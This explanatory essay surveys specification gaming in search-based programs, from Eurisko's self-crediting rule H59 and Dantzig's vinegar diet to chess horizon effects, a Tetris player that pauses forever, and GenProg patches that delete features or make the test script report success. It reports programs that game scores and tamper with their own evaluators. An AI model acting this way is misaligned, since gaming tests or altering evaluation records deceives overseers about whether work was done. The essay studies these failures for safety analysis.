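Eric Baum, who worked on economies of rules in the 1990s, attributed such failures to poor property rights. In his system, Hayek, the rules bid at auction for control of the whole problem. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its changes, keeps any reward that arrives in the meantime and then sells control to the next bidder. Trades between rules neither create nor destroy money.

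Suppose a rule buys a half-solved problem for 30 units. If the rule improves it, it might sell for 36, a profit of 6. If the rule does nothing, it should get back about 30 and make no profit. Adding a signature has no value because each problem has one owner at a time, and only the owner is paid.

Baum's arrangement replaces the faulty credit rule, but property rights among rules still depend on code that the rules cannot alter, which Lenat also found he needed. Otherwise, a rule could raise its own bank balance without trading. The arrangement fits a task that passes from one rule to the next. It fits Eurisko less well, because several heuristics might contribute to one conjecture, and a single owner would then collect the credit for all of them.

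### A rule that deleted itself, and faster code that did not work

H59 was one of several odd results of letting Eurisko work on itself. In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete.

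Lenat rightly calls this lucky. If a program had 20 other machine-made heuristics and worked through all 21 in random order, it would destroy ten on average before it reached the rule responsible. The heuristic was a bad general rule that the program applied consistently. It was not gaming anything, since it raised no score.

Eurisko could also recover from some of its mistakes. It once tried to broaden a useful heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND with an OR in the quick test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each one only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how they did. One that survived was a rule against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. The records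 led to the right result here because the failed rule had not altered them, whereas H59 had altered the lists of discoverers.

A different problem arose when Eurisko worked on Lisp, the language Lenat had written it in. He had given the program units for 200 common Lisp functions, including two that test for sameness. EQ quickly checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory. EQUAL checks whether two objects have the same contents, which can take longer. Two lists of the same three numbers, typed in separately, are EQUAL but not EQ.

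Eurisko collected examples of the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. One of its heuristics then suggested that EQUAL would run faster if it tried EQ first. To Lenat's surprise, it did, because of a small bug in that version of Lisp, which programmers could then fix at once.

The program then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Lenat had been fairly careful in choosing between the two, so most of these replacements were bugs, although a few were improvements. Eurisko also began using NCONC in place of APPEND. Both functions join two lists, but APPEND makes a copy, while NCONC saves time by altering the first list. Any other part of the program that relies on the original list will then have extra items at the end of its data.

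The general heuristic behind these changes was to replace one function with another wherever possible if the second could often do the same job with fewer resources. Because the condition was only "often", EQ would arguably meet it if it gave the same answer as EQUAL in 95 calls out of 100. The program would then run faster but be wrong five times. The heuristic credited the time saved even if some answers changed, while its author wanted to save time without changing any. This is a small case of misspecification, and it involved no tampering, because the new code really was faster.

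Eurisko eventually put the functions involved in a new category for functions that are fast but dangerous, which Lenat considers a useful concept for programmers. Its comparison of EQ and EQUAL had also led it to the concept of Lisp atoms, the basic symbols of the language. It could now damage its own working environment by overwriting part of what Lisp stores for atoms, and Lenat writes that it was then hard to stop the program from doing so.

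### What the recovered source code can settle

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check how Eurisko assigned its ratings. Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of the program. In November 2023, a few months after he died, a programmer known as White_Flame reported finding one (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). Lenat's doctoral thesis named the files that held AM, and a search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI computers. His directories there, which had been password-protected while he was alive, contained AM, Eurisko and material on the Traveller game.

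White_Flame thought the code looked complete, though dense and often without comments. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a version of the Lisp system that Lenat used. According to Sengul (2024), volunteers including some of Medley's original developers are adapting Medley to modern computers. Seveno4 has published Lenat's program with instructions for starting it and choosing how much it prints about what it is doing.

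Neither programmer's page mentions H59. The rule may well be missing from the files, because Eurisko synthesised it during a run and it would have survived only if somebody then saved the program's state. A fresh run starts from the saved units and makes some choices at random, so it might not produce the same rule again. Searching the files for the name could also mislead, because in the March 1981 log plain numbers belong to the rules Eurisko started with, and the heuristics it made itself have names such as H1-1 and H1-2.

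Anyone with the working program could run a more direct test by adding a rule that does what Lenat says H59 did, running Eurisko and watching the rule's Worth. If the Worth rose towards 999, that would confirm the central part of the story, whether or not the original rule survives. If it did not, the recovered version might already include the protected layer, or it might assign credit differently from the version in which H59 arose, and the code for updating Worth would show which.

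### Tampering without wanting a high score

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to guard against counterfeit utility, in which a system's measure of its own success rises but its actual success does not. He uses Eurisko as an example and describes the credit-taking rule as a parasite.

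Evaluator tampering is one way to produce counterfeit utility. H59 meets the definition of tampering because it raised a score by altering the records the program used to compute that score. But people usually discuss tampering as something an agent would do because it wanted a high score, which does not describe H59.

The difference is easiest to see in a program that predicts the results of its actions. Suppose a route planner can edit its map and is considering setting every length to zero. If it rates its options by the total it expects to display afterwards, the edit is its best option. If it rates them by how far the van must drive according to its present map, the edit is useless, because the van still has 3,100 metres to cover. Omohundro expects advanced systems to reason the second way and to protect their measures of success. Tomasik (2014) makes a similar distinction between simple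 learners that maximise an input signal and agents with goals about the outside world. He suggests that many agents would leave their reward signals alone, because they do not know how to fake them or because they see that faking would work against their present goals. He calls the argument speculative.

H59 did not compare options in either of these ways. Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it contained a goal, a forecast or any representation of Worth as something to increase. If a conjecture had a high Worth, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. It would have done the same if being listed had lowered its rating, but Eurisko would then soon have discarded it and Lenat would have had no such case to report.

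H59's behaviour is no better evidence that it wanted a high rating than the self-deleting heuristic's behaviour is that it wanted to be destroyed. It is simpler to say that both rules did what their code specified, and that this happened to raise H59's rating.

Eurisko generated many rules, rated them and gave more attention to those with high ratings, so a rule like H59 that raised its own rating by any means was more likely to survive. This also explains why Lenat had such trouble preventing the problem. H59 could not look for another method once he had blocked the first, as an agent that wanted a high score would, but the search could generate another rule with a different trick, and the ratings would favour that rule too. Much as with such an agent, the designer has to block every way of raising the score, not only the one already used.

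H59 is evidence that tampering does not always come from a flaw in a learned goal. Evaluator tampering requires a score that depends on records, a candidate that can change those records, and a search that keeps high-scoring candidates. Eurisko had all three by 1983, without a neural network or a training dataset.

### Is Eurisko too much of a learner to count?

Eurisko did learn, and the title of Lenat's paper calls it "A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts". No person wrote H59. It came out of a search that changed rules and kept the successful ones, which is close to training. Someone who believes that hand-written systems are safe could therefore reasonably object that H59 illustrates the danger of learning, and that the safe systems are those in which people write every rule.

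This is partly right. Eurisko is not a clear-cut example of a system without learning, and H59 alone would be weak evidence against the claim. Without the search for new heuristics, the weakness in the credit system would probably have done no harm, because no programmer would have bothered to write a rule that only took credit for other rules' discoveries.

The weakness was there before H59, however. The rule's high rating came from a procedure that Lenat designed, which counted names on a list as evidence of useful work. Eurisko produced H59 through learning, but if Lenat had typed it in himself, the program would still have listed it as a discoverer of every good conjecture and raised its Worth in the same way.

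By Lenat's account, what Eurisko had learned was a new action, H59, which exploited the score Lenat had originally given the program. Whether H59 also had an objective of its own, which would make it a case of inner misalignment, depends on how broadly one defines "objective".

Forbidding programs to write or change their own rules would have prevented H59, as well as the self-deleting heuristic and the faulty substitutions in Eurisko's code. It would not by itself have ruled out the lifeboat, which was a ship design rather than a rule.

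## How search exploits a hand-written score

A program that never searched over ship designs could not have found the lifeboat. Classic expert systems do not search this way, and their best-known fault is brittleness. MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for advising doctors on bacterial infections, was the model for many of them. It worked by backward chaining. It took a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would support it, and treated each rule's conditions as further conclusions to establish, until it reached questions a doctor could answer.

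Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), estimate that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competent work in many narrow fields. Such a system's performance collapses at the edge of its field. In their hypothetical example, a skin-disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. The car's age and spots would fit the diagnosis, and the program would have no rule for checking that the patient is alive.

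A wrong diagnosis did not raise any score that MYCIN was built to maximize. MYCIN gave each conclusion a number for its certainty, but it calculated that number from the doctor's answers and could not try other answers to raise it.

Some expert systems did search. Dendral, a chemistry program that Feigenbaum helped to build, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The rules of chemical bonding cut these to 14,715,814, and further knowledge of chemistry and of one type of measurement left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting a second type of measurement then left a single structure, so Dendral did not have to choose among candidates. Gaming is more likely when the rules leave many candidates and the program chooses among them by a numerical score.

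### A diet of vinegar and bouillon cubes

The mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method in the 1940s to solve linear programs. A linear program has quantities to choose, limits on weighted sums of those quantities, and a score that is also a weighted sum of them. The simplex method finds the best score that the limits allow.

An early test was to find the cheapest adequate diet, a problem with 77 unknowns and nine equations. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. The economist George Stigler had already found a diet costing $39.93 a year using his own heuristic.

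In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a linear program choose his meals (Dantzig, 1990, *The Diet Problem*). He did not care about saving money but disliked being hungry, so he wrote a score for feeling full, which counted each food's weight minus the weight of its water. The diet had to meet his nutritional requirements on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He loaded data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever it recommended.

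| Run | Most absurd item in the diet | Why the model allowed it | What changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar's water content as zero | Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | No limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran a day | No limit on bran | An upper limit on bran |
| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Nutrients much like those of bran, and no limit | Anne put him on a diet of her own |

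Dantzig tested the second menu by dissolving four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water, and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The organisers of Eurisko's tournament had relied on their entrants' good sense in much the same way. Dantzig then set a limit of three cubes, which he says was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

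The quantities are so extreme because the score is linear. The two-hundredth cube adds as much fullness as the first, so the program keeps adding cubes until it reaches a limit. If a cube has 4 grams of dry matter and 6 kilocalories, and a slice of bread has 18 grams and 80 kilocalories, the cube provides about 0.67 grams per kilocalorie and the bread about 0.23. Moving a kilocalorie from bread to bouillon therefore nearly triples the fullness it provides. At 6 kilocalories each, 200 cubes use 1,200 of the 1,500 kilocalories.

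The figure for vinegar is harder to reconcile with the calorie limit. Vinegar has roughly 200 kilocalories a litre, so the limit should have stopped the program at seven or eight litres, but 500 gallons is about 1,900 litres. Perhaps the data also gave vinegar almost no calories, or the figure was exaggerated in the nearly forty years before Dantzig published the story.

Only the vinegar depended on wrong data. The program would have recommended the bouillon cubes even with perfect data, because Dantzig had left out something he cared about. Each correction removed one absurd food, and the program then found another that scored almost as well. The program had learned nothing, and Dantzig had written its whole objective himself in a form that fit into one sentence.

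### Chess programs that pushed losses out of view

A chess program cannot follow most lines of play to the end of the game, so it looks ahead to a fixed depth and scores the positions it finds there. Depth is measured in plies, and one ply is a move by one player. The score comes largely from adding up the values of the pieces, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

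This design causes a failure that Hans Berliner named the "horizon effect". *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to an interaction between the score and the rule for ending the search. Events after the last ply searched don't affect the score, so a program can improve its score by delaying a loss until after that ply.

Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and White cannot save it. A program searching three plies finds that the bishop retreats and a black pawn advances to attack it, and correctly counts the bishop as lost.

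The program then finds a diversion in which White advances a pawn to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White then retreats the bishop on the third ply. The pawn move that traps the bishop would come on the fourth, so the program counts the bishop as safe and only a pawn as lost.

On its next turn the program finds the bishop in danger again. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), an updated version of a 1983 article, goes through the same position and shows the next sacrifice, a rook for a black bishop. The table counts White's losses assuming that White gets nothing for the trapped bishop.

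| White's choice | Balance the program sees | Balance after the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|
| Let the bishop go at once | −3 | −3 |
| Give up a pawn first | −1 | −4 |
| Then give up a rook for a bishop as well | −3 | −6 |

At the first decision, −1 looks better than −3. At the second, giving up the bishop would leave White at −4, so −3 now looks better. White ends up losing twice as much as it had to. Berliner had seen programs continue this way for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

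This counts as gaming under the test of whether the error raises the system's score. The program chose each sacrifice because it led to a better count at the final ply, and the count was meant to indicate the chance of winning.

The same fault can make a program pursue a gain it cannot keep. In another of Berliner's positions, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search finds a line that seems to achieve the goal. White exchanges pawns and then rooks, which takes four plies, and the knight reaches its square on the fifth. The search ends before Black can move the pawn, so the program does not detect that White has made exchanges it cannot take back for an advantage that lasts one move.

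#### The partial cure

The standard remedy is quiescence search. When the main search reaches its final ply, the program keeps searching, but considers only captures, until the position is quiet, and then counts the pieces. Without this step, a program might use its queen to take a defended pawn on the last ply and record a gain of 1. Quiescence search would include the recapture and record a loss of 8.

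The programs in Berliner's example already had quiescence search, but it didn't help because the continuation omits the black pawn's advance, which attacks the bishop without capturing anything. The diversion moved the problem out of the main search, which considers every move, and into the continuation. Adding more types of move to the continuation helps, but including all of them would just make it a deeper search with its own final ply.

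Richard Greenblatt, who wrote a leading chess program of the 1960s, had his program extend any new best line by two plies to see whether its advantage lasted. This extension exposes the trick with the bishop, but by Berliner's account it fails against threats that take two moves or more. He concluded that moving the horizon could not be an adequate answer. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules throughout its search. It did well on some tactical problems but played poor chess overall. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the effect an "unresolved defect" in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces.

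People could also exploit the fault. Friedel describes an endgame in which White could capture a knight stuck in the corner but would then lose to Black's pawns. Playing White against a popular chess computer of 1983, he moved his king away instead. The computer could have won by ignoring the knight, but it gave up one pawn and then another to delay the knight's capture, and the game became a draw. If he had taken the knight at once, the computer would have had no loss to postpone.

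Searching deeper does help with such positions. Friedel gives one in which old programs threw away a win by putting four pawns in a bishop's path to save a rook, and he notes that current programs find a forced mate in a second or two. Depth helps because the rules of chess define a true result, and a deeper search gets closer to it. Dantzig's diet problem had no such result for the computer to reach, so a faster machine would have given the same recommendation of vinegar in less time.

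### A game player that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy wrote a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. He describes it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), which appeared in the proceedings of a humorous conference, though he insists that the work is real. The program reads only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, not the picture or sound, and is based on the assumption that winning means making some of those numbers go up.

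It finds out which numbers from a recording of Murphy at play:

1. It looks for lists of memory locations whose values tended to rise during the recording. It compares the values on a list in order, like the digits of a number, so going from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2 counts as an increase.
2. It gives each list a weight, which is higher if the list ended the recording well above where it began.
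3. To play, it keeps about 40 possible sequences of button presses. It tries them out on a simulated console that it can return to any earlier state, then commits to the ten frames that lead to the best results, about a sixth of a second of play.

The method worked well on the early levels of Super Mario Bros. The program used a bug that counts any downward movement by Mario as stomping on an enemy, including an enemy above him. It did very badly at Tetris, where a player must pack falling pieces into complete rows. Placing a piece immediately earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and completed no rows. When the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

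Murphy offers a likely reason in his discussion of another game, Bubble Bobble. Some memory locations, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep changing during a pause, so the program probably scores a paused game as modest progress. His weighting rule gives the most weight to lists that rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest, as a clock does. The lists the program derived for Tetris appear to include some frame counters. While he was developing the program on Super Mario Bros., its store of possible futures sometimes filled up with sequences that pressed no buttons, and he had to cap their weight.

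In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program play better. It paused the game for about a thousand frames when its prospects were bad, searched random futures until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing at the end of a Tetris game can't lead to a similar recovery, because the same piece ends the game whenever play resumes.

#### Did the program learn its objective?

Murphy's program is a boundary case for the claim that hand-written objectives are safe. He wrote the rule that winning means rising numbers, but the recording of his play determined which numbers counted. A frame counter could enter the score because it rose while he played, even though he did not care about it. The flight-booking assistant of Shah and colleagues had a similar problem when more than one set of weights fitted Alice's choices. Someone defending the claim could fairly attribute the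 inclusion of frame counters to learning rather than to the hand-written rule.

The hand-written rule also caused failures by itself. In a karate game, the main aim is to reduce the opponent's health, but Murphy's score only tracked numbers that go up, so it could not represent that aim.

A hand-written score could have led to the same pause in Tetris. Suppose a programmer awards 1 point for each piece placed and deducts 1,000 for losing. When the next piece will end the game, playing on is worth about −999 and pausing is worth 0. Any search that includes the pause button will pause. Murphy's program could press Start, which pauses the game, because he had used it to get through the menus while recording.

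The program's limited lookahead also resembles a chess program's horizon. Its futures lasted at most 800 frames, or about 13 seconds. Murphy notes that the limit has to be longer than the interval between Mario's death and his return to play. The memory hardly changes during that interval, so with a shorter limit the program would not register the death as a loss.

### Why the best score disappoints

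All of these programs chose the candidate with the highest score, and this by itself makes that candidate's score an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose each candidate's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high value and a large error in its favor. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score of about 4.6 and a value of about 2.3.

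| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The overestimate grows with the search, from 1.1 to about 3.4, but the true value of the winner also rises on every line. A user who corrected for the curse by halving every score would still choose the same candidate and would still benefit from more search. The curse therefore explains why results fall short of their scores, but not how searching harder could leave the user worse off.

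Rare, very large errors can make a larger search produce a worse result. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 also has a faulty entry, like the vinegar's water content, that adds 100 to its score and is unrelated to its value. A search of 100 candidates usually includes no faulty one, and the winner is worth about 1.6 on average. A search of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and a faulty candidate always wins when there is one, so the winner's average value drops to about 1.0.

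### When more search does harm

People often use the name Goodhart's law for the idea that optimising a stand-in for what one wants can have bad results (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, 2026). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have described four mechanisms behind it. The regressional mechanism corresponds to the optimizer's curse, but the extremal mechanism better explains Dantzig's bouillon cubes.

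In the extremal case, the score is correlated with the true value over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among the meals people normally eat, those with more dry matter probably tend to be more filling, so Dantzig's score may have been quite a good guide for comparing a salad with a stew. It was useless for judging a diet of 200 bouillon cubes, because experience of ordinary meals doesn't cover such a diet. A strong search for high scores leads to extremes, where the evidence that supported the score no longer applies.

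#### What happens to the things a score leaves out

A score can also omit something that competes for resources with what it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's score covers only some of them. Improving any attribute uses up a limited resource, so the robot must make trade-offs.

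"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource for something in the score. The score would rise, so the robot could not yet have reached the highest-scoring state.

Their example is a website that ranks content for its users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so the site's utility is the sum of the four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the site starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each, and revenue and engagement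 at 1 each.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and utility both rise, so a designer who checked the results halfway would be pleased. After that, the score keeps rising while utility falls. Over the last 0.14 points of score, utility drops by nearly 1.9 points, and the site ends up worse than it was at the start.

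The general version of the result assumes that the person always values more of every attribute, and that no attribute can become extreme while utility stays above a fixed level. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any score that leaves it out will eventually push utility below any given level. These are strong assumptions. When an omitted attribute does not draw on the same resources as the others, or cannot fall very far, the loss may be small or absent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum need not be a bad outcome.

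The website example differs from the optimizer's curse, in which errors are independent of value, so a higher score still indicates higher value on average. On the website, past a certain point, each gain in score comes from sacrificing something the designer wanted to keep.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that a person can do better by revising the score at intervals as conditions change. Dantzig did much the same by adding a new limit after each menu, but after three rounds he still had no diet he could eat.

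#### A score with one wrong entry

Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026) found this model's result insightful but too narrow in the scores it considers, since a bad score could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues include scores of this type in their own work, and they also ask how accurate a score has to be to rule out disaster.

In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and both human value and the machine's score run from 0 to 1. A score is catastrophic in this model if optimising it hard enough drives human value to its minimum, whatever method the machine uses. If people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a score can be catastrophic even when it is wrong for only one state.

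They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches.

| Setting | Human value | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The score is right for three of the four settings, but a machine that chooses the highest-scoring setting will choose the crash. A weaker optimiser does less damage. In one method that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing a setting is proportional to e^(k × score), where k measures the strength of the optimisation. With k at 0, all four settings are equally likely and their average human value is 0.5. The average falls to about 0.26 with k at 10, and to below 0.01 with k at 50.

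Larger systems need a much more accurate score. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and the score would have to be right for all of them to rule out a catastrophic error. The requirement is looser if people regard many outcomes as perfect, because a catastrophic error then requires the score to be too low for every perfect state and too high for a bad one. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes at least 101 wrong entries.

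These worst-case results show that a nearly correct score can be disastrous, not that most nearly correct scores are. If the single error at the junction had been to rate the first setting at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the machine would still have made the right choice. But a designer who finds errors by testing typical cases cannot count on the remaining errors being harmless, because a search for the highest score favors entries that were scored too high.

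Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and occasional faulty entries, the top-scoring candidate was worth about 1.0 on average. A random choice from the top ten would be worth about 1.7, because usually at most two of the ten are faulty. With no faulty entries, choosing at random from the top ten would lower the average from 2.3 to about 1.9.

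### Planners that count their side effects

Another approach keeps the full search and changes the score so that it covers harm the designers did not list. Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues have worked on this for symbolic planners, which are hand-engineered search systems that describe the world as a list of facts, such as "the gate is shut". Each action is possible only under certain conditions and changes certain facts. The planner searches for the series of actions that makes the goal true with the lowest total penalty.

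Suppose a planner's goal is to get a parcel to a farmhouse. The van can open the farm gate, drive through and unload, which takes three actions. Shutting the gate afterwards would take a fourth. The goal does not include shutting the gate, so the planner picks the shorter plan and leaves it open, and sheep walk out. The search worked correctly, but it had this side effect because the goal specified only the delivery.

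A designer could forbid open gates, as Dantzig forbade more than three bouillon cubes, but would have to think of gates first. A more general method is to add a penalty for every fact that the plan changes and that isn't part of the goal. If the penalty is 2, the plan that leaves the gate open totals 3 + 2 = 5, and the plan that shuts it totals 4. Moving the van adds the same amount to both. The planner now shuts the gate, even though it has no information about sheep.

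Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI system for how much the world differs from how it would have been if the system had never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard their theorem as support for methods that limit impact. If every change is penalised, a robot can no longer lower an attribute omitted from its score without incurring a penalty.

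The designer also sets the size of the penalty by hand. If it were 0.5, the plan that leaves the gate open would total 3.5, and the planner would leave it open again. If it were very large, the planner might also avoid useful changes, such as clearing a fallen branch from the track, because the penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. Giving each fact its own weight would solve this, but it would require the designer to know which facts matter, which was the original difficulty.

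The penalty also applies only to facts in the planner's list. If the list has no entry for the newly sown strip beside the track, driving over it incurs no penalty.

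## Programs and controllers that meet a formal specification and miss its purpose

A side-effect penalty is still a number that a designer has to tune. Software engineers often use a stricter objective, which a candidate either meets or fails. A test suite, for example, lists inputs and the output that each should produce. The objective can also be a logical formula, and a machine can sometimes prove that a program satisfies it on every input. Some proposals for safe AI rely on such proofs. A pass-or-fail objective has no extreme scores, but many candidates may pass, including some that nobody would want.

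### Repairing a program until its tests pass

GenProg is a search program from around 2010 that repairs bugs in other programs. It needs a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug, and it works as follows:

1. It makes many variants of the faulty program by deleting a statement, or by inserting or substituting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program.
2. It scores each variant by the number of tests it passes.
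3. It combines and changes the best variants, and stops when one passes every test.

People wrote the score and the editing rules, and GenProg cannot change either of them, so it is a fixed-objective search system.

Suppose a bank's program should refuse any transfer larger than the customer's balance, but by mistake it also refuses a transfer of exactly the balance. Of its ten tests, nine make small transfers and pass, and one transfers the whole balance and fails. Correcting the comparison would make all ten pass. Deleting the check would get the same score because no test attempts an overdraft, but it would let customers transfer money they did not have. Deletion is also easier to find, because GenProg can delete any statement but can correct the comparison only if the right version already exists somewhere in the program.

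In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in widely used open-source software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the published patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it actually removed the bug. They also built Kali, a tool that can do little except remove code.

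| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's 55 reported fixes consisted of 414 patches, often several for one bug. Of these, 110 were plausible and only 5 were correct. These verdicts are easy to check because Qi and colleagues have a test that exposes the fault in each incorrect patch. They also note that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did, so a tool could not have fixed them in the ordinary sense.

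#### Patches that passed without giving the right output

The other 304 patches failed on inputs that were already in the test suite. GenProg accepted them because of two faults in how it ran the tests.

The first fault affected libtiff, a library for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally and did not check the image it produced. This let through 137 bad patches.

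The second affected PHP, where the program under repair was the PHP language's interpreter. The test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the script's result as well as the behaviour under test. If the patched interpreter crashed in a certain way, or made the script exit with the code for success, GenProg recorded a pass. Of 196 PHP patches, 167 passed this way.

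The PHP patches come close to evaluator tampering, because each candidate changed part of the system used to evaluate it. As with Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic, a search that kept whatever scored well was enough to produce this behavior.

#### Patches that deleted the feature

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or to one inserted statement that ended a function or the program early. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature let the program pass the suite. Researchers call this overfitting the test suite, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

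Some of the deletions were dangerous. The patches for one libtiff bug removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches removed the code that frees memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

Qi and colleagues used Kali to test how much of GenProg's results came from deleting code. Kali can only force a condition to be always true or always false, make a function return early, or remove a statement, yet it did as well as AE and better than GenProg. Qi and colleagues do not recommend it for repairing software, but they think its patches can help a developer locate a bug.

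Improving the test suite did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, which all passed the tests but were wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg found no patches.

The better tests stopped the gaming but didn't lead to correct repairs. One reason may be that GenProg's edits could seldom produce one. A later tool with a richer set of edits could in principle reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could reach only 3 of those 20. Another possible reason is that the score gave the search little guidance. A program that fails one test out of ten starts with a score of nine, and until a variant scores ten, the score doesn't show which of the variants scoring nine is closest to a repair.

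### Controllers that make the assumption false

A logical formula can specify behavior for every input, not just for a list of examples. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a formula for how a controller should behave, and a program searches for a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The program treats this as a game between the controller and the environment, and either returns a winning strategy for the controller or reports that none exists.

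Few controllers can succeed in every environment. A lift, for example, cannot reach the third floor if someone holds its door open for ever. Engineers therefore write specifications of the form "if the environment meets assumption A, the system guarantees G". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a specification to a coach's promise to the team's owners that the team will win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

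In logic, "if A, then G" is false only when A is true and G is false. The last column of the table ranks the outcomes in another way, which Bloem and colleagues suggest for parts that have to work together. Only the order of the numbers in that column matters.

| A | G | "If A, then G" | Payoff for a cooperative controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 1 |
| True | False | False | 0.25 |
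| False | True | True | 0.75 |
| False | False | True | 0 |

In the bottom row, the specification is satisfied even though neither side has done what it should. That row may be the easiest to reach for a controller that can make A false.

#### A crossing that never turns green

One example in Bloem and colleagues' paper, about requests and grants, can be restated as a pedestrian crossing. Assumption A is that people will go on pressing the button forever, and that after each press nobody presses again until the light turns green. Guarantee G is that the light turns green one step after every press.

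A controller that never shows green satisfies this specification. If someone presses the button at step 1, the light stays red. If anyone presses again, the second part of A is false. If nobody does, the presses have stopped for good and the first part is false. Either way A is false, so "if A, then G" is true even though the pedestrian never gets a green light.

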